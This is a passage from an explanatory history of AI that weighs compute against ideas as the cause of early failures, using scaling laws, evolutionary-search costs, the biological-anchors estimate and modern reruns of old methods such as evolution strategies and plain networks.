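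IEEE Spectrum describes data as the last obstacle for neural networks. According to its history, researchers already had the theory and growing computer power, but most applications had to wait until the web filled with text and pictures. The 2012 ImageNet contest suggests that data was not enough on its own. AlexNet, a many-layered network trained on graphics chips, had an error rate of 15 per cent, while the next-best entry had 26 per cent. All the entrants had access to the same collection of more than a million labelled images, so the difference came from the method and the compute.

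A lack of data can't explain every early failure either. Computing the AND of two bits involves only four cases, and Friedberg could run his learner on them as often as necessary. A program can also generate unlimited examples of parity, or play checkers against itself. The data shortage matters mainly for tasks such as vision, speech and language, where the examples have to come from the world.

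Supporters of the compute explanation can reply that large datasets depend on cheap computing. At four characters per token, Llama 3.1's training text is about 6 × 10^13 characters long. The tape drives used with the IBM 704 read 15,000 characters per second, so one drive would have needed about 130 years to read the text once. Much of that text exists in digital form only because billions of people own computers and phones. Even IBM's speech system, which used far less data, needed a mainframe running overnight to transcribe each sentence.

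The reply is weaker for smaller datasets. By the earlier estimate, a 704 could have processed about 1.9 million examples in a year with the largest network that fit in its memory. A picture from 400 sensors fits on one punched card. If drawing, labelling and punching each picture took a minute, preparing 1.9 million of them would have taken 16 people one year. This would have been expensive but possible. Researchers who trained their machines on a few hundred patterns could have collected thousands of times more, but they had little reason to think the effort would be worthwhile.

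### New ideas on large computers

Some leading researchers still share McCarthy's doubts about current ideas, but not his confidence in small machines. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later became chief scientist at OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He also said that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on new ideas against competitors with more compute.

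His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is not quite fair, because children may inherit some of their knowledge through evolution. But if a machine could learn as much as a child from as few words, the Mark I, which was shown 11 kilobytes, would seem to have been limited more by a lack of ideas about how to use data than by a lack of data.

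## What a given increase in compute buys

Whether an early method mainly lacked compute or ideas depends on how its results on a given task improve as compute grows. A large modern run uses about 10^18 times as much compute as the larger experiments of the 1950s, and the table shows how much an increase of that size improves results in four cases.

| How results grow | Example | Calculation | Gain from 10^18 times more compute |
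|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | One threshold unit learning exclusive-or | | None |
| Exponential cost | Blind search for a string of bits, where each extra bit doubles the work | 18 ÷ log₁₀ 2 | About 60 more bits |
| Exponential cost | Looking ahead in chess, with 35 possible moves in each position | 18 ÷ log₁₀ 35 | About 12 more half-moves (single turns) |
| Polynomial cost | A method whose running time grows as the cube of the problem's size | 10^(18 ÷ 3) | A problem a million times larger |
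| Power law | An error that falls as compute to the power −0.05 | 10^(18 × 0.05) | An error about eight times smaller |

The calculations for exponential cost count how many times one can multiply by 2, or by 35, before reaching 10^18.

### Raising a ceiling

A single threshold unit gets at most three of the four exclusive-or cases right, because no setting of its weights computes the function. If training continues, Rosenblatt's rule will keep changing the weights forever.

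The effect of extra compute is harder to predict for a perceptron with a middle layer, because a researcher can use it for more association units as well as longer training. Rosenblatt's construction with one unit for every possible pattern removes the ceiling. But each additional sensor doubles the number of patterns, and therefore of units, so 10^18 times more compute allows at most 60 more sensors than the 400 the Mark I already had. This is a worst case, since a task with some regularity may need far fewer units.

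### When every step multiplies the work

A chess program can avoid much of the work of looking ahead. Suppose it has found a move worth 4 and starts on another. If the opponent's first reply brings the second move down to 1, the program can drop that move without looking at the other replies. When this pruning is ideal, which requires always trying the best move first, the number of positions to examine falls to about its square root. By examining the same 10^18 positions, the program can then look about 23 half-moves ahead instead of 12.

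Moravec charted a ten-million-fold growth in search for chess programs up to Deep Blue. That growth adds only 4.5 to 9 half-moves of depth, depending on the pruning, but together with better programming it was enough to beat the world champion. So extra compute can help even when the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, but only if the task is within a few steps of what the method can already do.

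Each program available to Friedberg's learner had 64 instructions, so even with only two options for each instruction there would be 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible programs. With a thousand options, there would be 10^192. Multiplying several hundred thousand tries by 10^18 would give enough to cover the smaller space thousands of times over, but only a tiny fraction of the larger one.

But the share of programs that work matters more than the total. If Minsky's comparison with chance applies to the simplest tasks, blind guessing found a working program in about 300 tries. Suppose a harder task combines several of these simple ones, and a program succeeds only if it gets all of them right at once. Each added task multiplies the number of tries by 300, so 10^18 times more compute is enough to add about seven tasks. The learner needed around 300,000 tries per simple task, so the same increase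 is enough to add about three.

If a program can instead solve one simple task, keep the solution and then start on the next, the times add up rather than multiply. Doubling the compute then doubles the number of tasks it can solve. This explains why Friedberg and colleagues had some success with dividing a problem into parts. On a long enough list of tasks, making the time grow proportionally rather than exponentially helps more than any given increase in compute.

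### Learning parity with backpropagation

Backpropagation removed the perceptron's limit on learning parity. Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, measured how much training parity took. They gave each network twice as many hidden units as inputs and showed it every possible input pattern in turn. Training stopped when every answer was within 0.1 of the correct one.

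Learning time varied so much from run to run that they trained the smaller networks 10,000 times with each combination of settings. For networks with up to five inputs, they also searched for the settings that gave the fastest learning, since using the same settings for every size might have favoured one size over another.

| Inputs (n) | Possible patterns | Average training time (patterns shown) | Time ÷ 4^n |
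|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 265 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,100 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 20,000 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 100,000 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 7.6 |

The last column stays roughly level, so each added input multiplies the training time by about four. The number of patterns doubles, and the number of times the network has to see each one roughly doubles too. The rise at the end of the column may reflect poorer settings, because Tesauro and Janssens did not fully tune the networks with seven and eight inputs, and they thought those times were accurate only to within 50 per cent. They called the evidence for fourfold growth suggestive but not conclusive.

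At that rate, 10^18 times more compute allows about 30 more inputs, or slightly fewer after accounting for the larger network. Going from eight inputs to the Mark I's 400 would take about 10^236 times more compute. Tesauro and Janssens concluded that learning such functions was "no longer impossible as with perceptron networks" but still "effectively intractable". Quickprop, a later and faster version of backpropagation, needed only about a tenth as many passes through the patterns at eight inputs. But the number of passes still roughly doubled with each added input, so the improvement allowed only one or two more inputs.

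Parity itself is easy to compute by counting the inputs that are on. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so with 10^18 times more compute, a program could handle 10^18 times as many. The exponential growth in compute comes from the learning method described above, and a different method can avoid it.

### Costs that grow more slowly

The gap in compute helps far more when the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving n equations in n unknowns by the method taught in school takes roughly n^3 steps. A researcher could use this method to calculate the best weights for a machine like ADALINE directly, without repeated small corrections. With 10^18 times more compute, ADALINE could have 17 million weights instead of 17. It would still be limited, though, because its answer would depend on a single weighted sum of its inputs.

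Hinton argued that the time needed to train a many-layered network on an ordinary computer also grows roughly as the cube of its number of weights. With W weights, processing one example takes time proportional to W, good performance on new examples typically requires about W training examples, and training may need about W rounds of corrections. By this estimate, 10^18 times as much compute could take a network from 512 adjustable connections, as many as the Mark I had for one response unit, to 512 million. Such estimates depend heavily on the task, and Hinton's can't hold for parity.

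### Neural scaling laws

In tasks such as predicting text, a system can keep improving without ever being completely right. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates error to compute, model size or data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted several to language models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured error as "loss", which depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives zero. With the best model size for each compute budget, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a trend that held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

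The exponent is small, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. A factor of 10^18 is a million cubed, so it halves the loss three times, to about an eighth of its original value. This greatly improves the model's predictions, since a loss of 8 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 3,000, while a loss of 1 corresponds to better than one in three.

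The trend can't continue forever, as Kaplan and colleagues recognised. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a writer could often have continued a sentence in several ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the runs.

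Because of the floor, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the total loss understates how fast the reducible part falls. Suppose ten times more compute lowers the loss from 4 to 3.57, as an exponent of −0.05 implies, and the floor is 2 (an illustrative number). The reducible loss then falls from 2 to 1.57, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.11. If that rate continued for 18 orders of magnitude, the reducible loss would shrink about 80-fold, although the total would only halve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the loss as a floor plus a power of compute.

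### How much of the gain depends on data

The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as another model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the training schedule. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how long training lasted, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

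The disagreement affects how much of the early experiments' failure compute alone can explain. Multiplying compute by 10^18 calls for about 70,000 times more data under the 2020 rule and a billion times more under the 2022 rule. If the data stays the same, so does the term B/D^β, which limits how far extra compute can lower the loss. More compute would therefore have kept improving an early network only if its training data had grown too.

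The comparison earlier in this history fits the 2022 rule well. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 10^14 times the compute an IBM 704 could supply in a year, so the rule implies about 10^7 times as many weights and examples. The actual ratios were 12 million for weights and 8 million for examples. This match is only partly independent evidence for the rule, because developers had used scaling laws to plan their models since 2020.

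Later work has corrected the details and largely kept the pattern. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data behind the 2022 formula and found that the published constants didn't fit them adequately. But two of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods did not rely on that formula, and both also supported increasing data and weights nearly equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of data to weights stays nearly constant as long as α and β are about equal.

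*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the same analysis to models that refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. As compute increased, the best model size and amount of data again grew at equal rates, but the lowest loss the diffusion models could reach was higher, and they needed 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla rule would prescribe. Two methods can therefore follow laws of the same form but have different limits on performance. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes each doubling of model size or data as lowering the loss by only a few per cent.

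Power laws also appear in much smaller networks. In the mid-1990s, Müller, Finke and colleagues trained small networks with backpropagation for *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*. They found that the error was inversely proportional to the number of training examples once that number was large enough. For a network of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of examples, so ten times more compute would leave a tenth of the error. In language models, the same increase lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Predicting how much more compute would help a method therefore requires measuring the exponent, even if the method is known to follow a power law.

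### The cost of evolution

For evolutionary search, how fast the work grows with the size of the problem depends on how informative the score is, as in the earlier example of a 64-bit string. If the score counts correct bits, doubling the string's length slightly more than doubles the number of tries and doubles the work of scoring each one, so the total work grows slightly more than fourfold. With 10^18 times more compute, the search could handle a string about 400 million times as long. If the score only shows whether the whole string is right, the same increase adds only about 60 bits to the length the search could handle.

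Nobody knows which of these is closer to the problem of producing intelligence by selection. But natural evolution did produce it, so Ajeya Cotra used the computation in animal nervous systems as one guide to the training compute for AI that would transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached the total in three steps:

1. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
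2. About 10^21 small animals like nematodes, which are tiny worms, were alive at any time.
3. Each performed about 10,000 operations per second, so together they performed 10^25.

Multiplying 10^25 operations per second by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 operations. Cotra treated a nematode as the typical ancestor because tiny animals are so numerous. By her figures, all the human brains alive today would add only about 7 × 10^24 operations per second, and far fewer people were alive for most of history.

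At this rate, training Grok 4 used as much computation as about 50 seconds of evolution. A computation of 10^41 operations is 32 orders of magnitude larger than Rosenblatt's 1960 simulations, and training compute has grown by only 18 orders of magnitude since then.

However, 10^41 could be far too low because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't show that repeating the process once would work. If it succeeds on one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to need a million attempts, and the estimate rises from 10^41 to 10^47.

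Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses and birds, as Moravec had pointed out, which reduces this worry somewhat because observers could have existed even if it hadn't. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, so this evidence doesn't rule out a lucky step before that ancestor.

Another objection, from Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), is that the estimate covers brains but not the environment they evolved in, which a programmer would have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of such criticisms, lists an estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth at the molecular level. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much detail would be necessary, and think an artificial environment designed to reward intelligence would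 probably work better.

There are also good reasons to think 10^41 is too high. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of ability.

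Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation an engineer would save by avoiding this waste, but suggested it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those savings would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 operations. The lowest of these is far less than developers now use to train a single model, while the middle one is about 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. We therefore can't tell from the evolution estimate whether Barricelli's or Friedberg's successors mainly needed larger computers.

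### Which early methods could have gained

Of the experiments of the 1950s, Samuel's checkers program had the clearest use for 10^18 times more compute. Ideal pruning would reduce a complete search of checkers from Minsky's 10^40 choices to about 10^20 positions. A 704 ran 1.4 × 10^9 simple instructions in ten hours, so 10^18 times as many would allow about 14 million per position. Moravec's figure for chess was 16,000 instructions per position, which would leave a margin of nearly 1,000 times for imperfect pruning. The program could then play perfectly by searching, but its learning would still have been limited to weighing the features Samuel had supplied.

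On tasks where random features are informative, a much larger middle layer and more examples could have improved perceptrons. More compute would have helped them little or not at all on parity, or when they had a single layer connected directly to the sensors. It could have improved backpropagation much more on speech, images and text, provided that the data grew as well, and backpropagation's slow progress on parity would have been a poor predictor of its results on those tasks.

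Friedberg's original learner would have gained very little from more compute on tasks that required several things to be right at once. Evolutionary search in general could have gained enormously where partial success earned a better score, so a larger computer would have been most useful to someone who had also found a way to reward partly correct programs.

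## What old methods do with modern compute

Growth rates only predict how much an old method would gain from a bigger computer. Since 2010, several research teams have run old or simple methods with far more compute and measured the results. None of them repeated a 1950s experiment changing only the computer. They also had more training data, better network designs or an already trained model, so compute can explain only part of each success.

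### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

By 2010, most researchers who worked on handwritten digits had turned from plain networks to more complicated methods. Backpropagation seemed to work badly in networks with many layers, because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through them. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks only needed more training.

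They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their best network had five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 12 million weights. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. Without the card, training would have taken about six months.

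The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35 per cent. The previous record, from a more complex method, was 0.39 per cent, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units had reached 0.70 per cent in 2003. A network with a single layer of weights connected directly to the pixels still gets several digits in every hundred wrong however long it trains, because one weighted sum per digit can't express the differences between shapes.

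Training involved more than 10^15 weight updates. At six operations per weight for each example, that is at least 6 × 10^15 operations, or about ten million times the number used in the 1986 backpropagation experiments. An IBM 704 would have needed more than 15,000 years to perform them.

The team combined an old learning rule with a new supply of examples. Before every pass through the training set, they stretched, rotated and bent all 60,000 images to imitate the variation in people's handwriting. The network therefore rarely saw the same image twice, and judging by the number of weight updates, it saw at least 80 million. The team also built some human knowledge into the distortions, for instance by rotating 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. They reported no large network trained only on the undistorted images, so we can't tell how well a large network would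 have done with just the original 60,000.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their best network took five times as long to train as their smallest and lowered the error from 0.49 to 0.35 per cent. The shape of the network also mattered, since one with nine hidden layers trained for almost as long as the best network but had an error of 0.44 per cent.

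### Photographs and missing structure

Photographs are a harder test for a plain network. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small group of weights at every position in the picture, so what they learn about one corner applies to the others. A plain network lacks this structure and would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. It has trouble recognizing an object that has moved, as Rosenblatt's perceptron did with a square.

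*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) measured how far scale can make up for this. The table gives some of its results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. "Altered copies" are pictures the team flipped, cropped or blended during training.

| Network and training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 only, 100 passes | 58.1 |
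| Plain, CIFAR-10 only, altered copies, 1,000 passes | 70.1 |
| Plain, CIFAR-10 only, altered copies, 5,000 passes | 75.4 |
| Plain, first trained on 12 million other photographs | 69.9 |
| Plain, first trained on altered copies of the 12 million | 91.5 |
| The same with twice the depth | 94.2 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 only, altered copies | 93.2 |

The plain network gained about five percentage points from five times as many passes. Altering the 12 million photographs added more than 21 points, with almost no extra arithmetic in the network. A network trained on 12 million extra unaltered photographs did no better than one trained only on altered copies of CIFAR-10.

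The deepest network had 124 million weights and made 800 passes through the 12 million photographs, so its training compute was about

6 × 1.24 × 10^8 × 1.2 × 10^7 × 800 ≈ 7 × 10^18 operations.

This much compute is ten billion times the estimate for Rosenblatt's 1960 simulations, and a single graphics card could supply it in about four days. With this compute and enough data, a plain network caught up with a small convolutional one on CIFAR-10, but it remained far behind on the larger ImageNet test.

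The plain networks differed somewhat from those of 1986. They had shortcuts that carried signals past a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer. The team also trained them with an update rule from 2023. Bachmann and colleagues found that even their simplest design needed layer normalisation to train successfully at every size, so making an old network larger would not have been enough.

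The error that training can remove fell as a power of compute, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.35 depending on the task, so ten times the compute would leave between 45 and 76 per cent of it. Bachmann and colleagues calculated that a tenfold increase is best used on about 4.5 times as many examples and only 2.2 times as many weights, whereas the rule for language models multiplies both by about 3.2. A network with less built-in structure needs more data to compensate, so its success is harder to credit to compute alone.

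### Evolution strategies on a thousand processors

The evolutionary methods have had a similar revival. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg described in the early 1970s, are a form of evolutionary search for problems whose settings are numbers, such as the weights of a network. One round has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the network and add a little random noise to every weight in each copy.
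2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record its score relative to the average.
3. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average the results over all copies, and move the original weights a small step in that direction.

Suppose there are two weights and two copies. The first copy's noise is (1, 2) and its score is 1 above average. The second copy's noise is (1, −2) and its score is 1 below. The average of score times noise is (0, 2), so the method leaves the first weight alone and raises the second. Both copies had changed the first weight by the same amount, so that change can't explain the difference between their scores.

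This is a crude form of credit assignment, since every weight shares the credit for the whole network's result, as every instruction did in Friedberg's learner. It works better for networks because small changes to the weights have nearly independent effects that add up.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied evolution strategies to 51 Atari games. With 720 processors, training took about an hour per game. They compared the method with A3C, a standard method that learns from rewards by backpropagation, using roughly equal compute for each. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

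The method suits large groups of computers because the processors need to exchange only scores, not millions of weights. In a test with a simulated walking figure, 18 processor cores took about 11 hours and 1,440 cores took ten minutes. The larger group used more compute in total, about 240 core-hours compared with 200.

More processors did not solve every problem. When Salimans and colleagues started from a standard network for Atari games, the noisy copies sometimes chose the same action whatever was on the screen. The copies then behaved alike, so selection had no differences to act on, which is Minsky's mesa phenomenon again. The team fixed this with virtual batch normalization, a 2016 technique that rescales the network's signals using a fixed set of examples. With this change, small differences between pictures led to different actions. The team describes the method as brittle without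 such changes.

### A genetic algorithm against random search

Minsky had asked how Friedberg's learner compared with blind guessing. Few later studies of learning include that comparison, but *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) does. It compares blind guessing with a very simple genetic algorithm that evolved networks of more than four million weights to play 13 Atari games.

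Each generation had 1,000 networks. After all had played, the algorithm kept the best one unchanged and replaced the rest with noisy copies of the top scorers. Unlike an evolution strategy, it didn't average over the copies to estimate which way to change the weights. For comparison, the team also generated networks with random weights, tested them on about the same total number of game frames, and kept the best. The table shows scores on five of the games, including those of DQN, a well-known method based on backpropagation.

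| Game | Random search, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 6 billion frames | DQN, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 | 797 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 1,422 | 163 |
| Asteroids | 1,307 | 1,661 | 2,700 | 1,365 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 850 | 5,861 |
| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 80 | 729 |

The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine of them. Friedberg's learner had failed to beat random search. When the team ran the algorithm for six times as long, its score improved on every game, by amounts ranging from 7 per cent on Seaquest to 197 per cent on Kangaroo.

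Random search beat DQN on three games, including Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. One random network made the right jumps, built the igloo and walked in. Such and colleagues suggest that some of these games are easier than the low scores of leading methods made them seem. A high score on Frostbite, even one that beats DQN's, is therefore weak evidence of learning unless we know how well random search scores.

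The team used DQN's network design and its way of feeding pictures to the network. The design was convolutional, so it included much of the structure that Bachmann and colleagues left out. Unlike Friedberg's tasks, the games also awarded points along the way.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of score can matter. A robot in a maze received more reward the closer it got to the goal in a straight line, which led it into a dead end where the genetic algorithm got stuck. When Such and colleagues instead rewarded behaviour unlike anything seen earlier in the run, an existing idea called novelty search, the same algorithm found the goal.

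### Evolving a model that already works

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies evolution strategies to language models already trained by backpropagation, fine-tuning them for a particular task. In the main test, Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

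Researchers fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per round. Earlier teams had used 10,000 copies or more for networks of a few million weights. One 3-billion-weight model solved 10 per cent of a set of problems before fine-tuning and 60.5 per cent afterwards. The same model reached 32.5 per cent with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same question and uses backpropagation to favour the better ones.

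Researchers at Berkeley did not find the same advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different one of GRPO. Both teams tested two of the same models on Countdown:

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues (%) | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues (%) | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues (%) | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues (%) |
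|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

For the Llama model, the two teams got almost equal results with evolution strategies, and nearly all the difference between their findings is in the GRPO results. Qiu and colleagues had tried several GRPO settings for each model, but the Berkeley team evidently got much better results with it. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by four percentage points or less. Evolution strategies can therefore fine-tune a language model, but the claim that they do it better than GRPO has not held up.

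Abdi and colleagues also found that training a model on Countdown with the evolution strategy lowered its accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense by about 10 per cent. This accuracy kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off. GRPO caused no such decline. The evolution strategy moved the weights about 1,000 times as far in total as GRPO did, including many weights that had little to do with the task.

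The starting point matters most for comparing this work with the 1950s. If the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has eight billion weights and was among those that Qiu and colleagues used, saw as much text as the largest, its training took

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 7.5 × 10^23 operations

before the first mutation. By then the model could read the question and write an arithmetic expression. Evolution only had to improve on this, which may be why 30 copies were enough. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few independent directions of change may matter in a trained model, however many weights it has.

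New methods are also reducing the computing resources that large-scale evolution needs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the ordinary method draws nearly 17 million random numbers for each copy of the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which in its simplest form draws only one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and multiplies them to produce all 17 million values. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), Kaya and Hashemi calculated that, under a simplifying assumption, this shortcut makes the estimated direction only about 0.1 per cent noisier at this width. They also found a way to test each direction once instead of twice. Given the same running time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none.

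### Mutations written by a language model

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs, as Friedberg tried to do. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution to a problem. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. The system has produced new results in mathematics.

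Selection works here much as it did in earlier evolutionary searches, but variation works very differently. Friedberg's learner replaced instructions without information about what they did. A language model was trained on a great deal of human code, so its changes usually make some sense. People also prepare the search by describing the problem to AlphaEvolve and supplying a program to start from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, reports that they spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide the search toward valid solutions.

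A natural baseline is to prompt the language model for a solution repeatedly, without showing it earlier attempts. This amounts to random search with well-informed guesses. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same kind, compared its full method with this baseline and with a simpler form of evolution. When packing 32 circles into a square, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, simple evolution eventually matched the full method but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Selection therefore improves on the language model's guesses, though how much depends on how well it is designed.

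More rounds of evolution don't always help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a version of AlphaEvolve that can also search the scientific literature for ideas. In a task on predicting the properties of molecules, the starting program scored 0.791. Without the literature search, the best program scored 0.797 and appeared in the first generation, so later generations added nothing. With the literature search, the score reached 0.815 after five generations, so in this case the search was limited by a lack of new ideas rather than by compute.

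### Compute and everything else that changed

A few comparisons in these studies come close to changing only compute. Such and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm on the same games for six times as long, and Bachmann and colleagues trained the same network for five times as many passes over the data. Both increases helped, but each was less than one order of magnitude, while the compute gap is 18 orders of magnitude. The studies with much larger increases also changed the data, the network or the starting point.

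For evolution, the most important change is in what the algorithm mutates. A small change to a weight usually changes a network only slightly, while a single wrong instruction can ruin a program. *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* makes this point about Tierra, a simulated world from around 1990 in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory. Because almost any random change breaks a program in most programming languages, Tierra's designer created a language of exactly 32 five-bit instructions, so that flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. He also started the world with a program that could already copy itself, whereas Barricelli had started with random numbers.

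These successes show that variation and selection can work at scale when small changes have small effects, partial progress raises the score, and the search starts somewhere useful. Friedberg's learner had none of these advantages, so the later results are weak evidence of how it would have done on a faster machine.

Several of the additions were products of compute, which gives the compute explanation some support. Nobody could have started from a trained language model before computers were fast enough to train one, and generating endless distorted digits also took machine time. But Tierra's instruction set and novelty search took thought and very little arithmetic.

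### What a clean test would look like

A clean test of Friedberg's learner would keep his simulated computer, tasks, 64-instruction programs and rule for giving credit, and change only the number of tries. Random search would get the same number of tries. The test would need many runs, because the time to the first success depends heavily on luck.

This would now be cheap. The task made of two simple ones, which would have taken a million hours, comes to about 1.4 × 10^14 instructions at the 704's speed of 40,000 per second. One core of an ordinary processor, at an assumed billion instructions per second, would finish in

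1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 10^9 = 140,000 seconds,

or about 39 hours. If blind guessing solves a simple task in about 300 tries, it should solve two at once in about 90,000 tries, which would take the same core less than a second.

Learning three tasks at once would take the learner over a thousand years on one core, or more than a year on a thousand cores. Random search should manage three in under a minute and four in a few hours. These predictions assume that the odds multiply, as the estimate of a million hours did. If the learner carried over something useful from one part of a task to another, it would do better than predicted and might overtake random search. That would be the first good evidence that it had mainly lacked compute.

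If anyone has published such a rerun, it isn't well known. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) does report on reviving two old programs, though, the Heuristic Compiler of 1961 and KBEmacs of 1984, after a search of Herbert Simon's papers turned up a listing of the older one. Both are symbolic programs that don't learn from trials, so running them for longer would not test whether a lack of compute explains early AI failures.

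The equivalent test for Rosenblatt's perceptron would keep the random fixed wiring and the original learning rule, and enlarge only the middle layer and the number of examples. MNIST would be a suitable task because many other methods have results on it to compare against.

Barricelli's experiment would be the easiest to run for longer, since a modern computer could produce more generations in a second than he produced in months. It would also be the hardest to judge, because someone would first have to decide what the organisms must do for the experiment to count as a success.

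## What modern methods could have done on early computers

Another way to separate compute from ideas is to keep the old computer and change the method. By Epoch AI's estimates, the backpropagation experiments of 1986 used 6.7 × 10^8 operations, slightly fewer than Rosenblatt's simulations of 1960. An IBM 704 could have performed that many operations in about 16 hours, so the number of operations didn't rule out a demonstration of backpropagation in 1960.

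Memory probably didn't rule it out either. At six operations per connection per example, a network that filled the 704's 32,768 words could train on only about 3,400 examples in 6.7 × 10^8 operations. Tesauro and Janssens needed more examples than that to teach a tiny network the parity of five bits, so the networks of 1986 must have been much smaller than the 704's memory allowed.

The programming looks manageable too. Rosenblatt's simulations already passed signals through thousands of connections, and backpropagation adds a second pass through the same connections in reverse. It also requires each unit's output to follow a smooth curve, which a programmer could have stored as a table of values.

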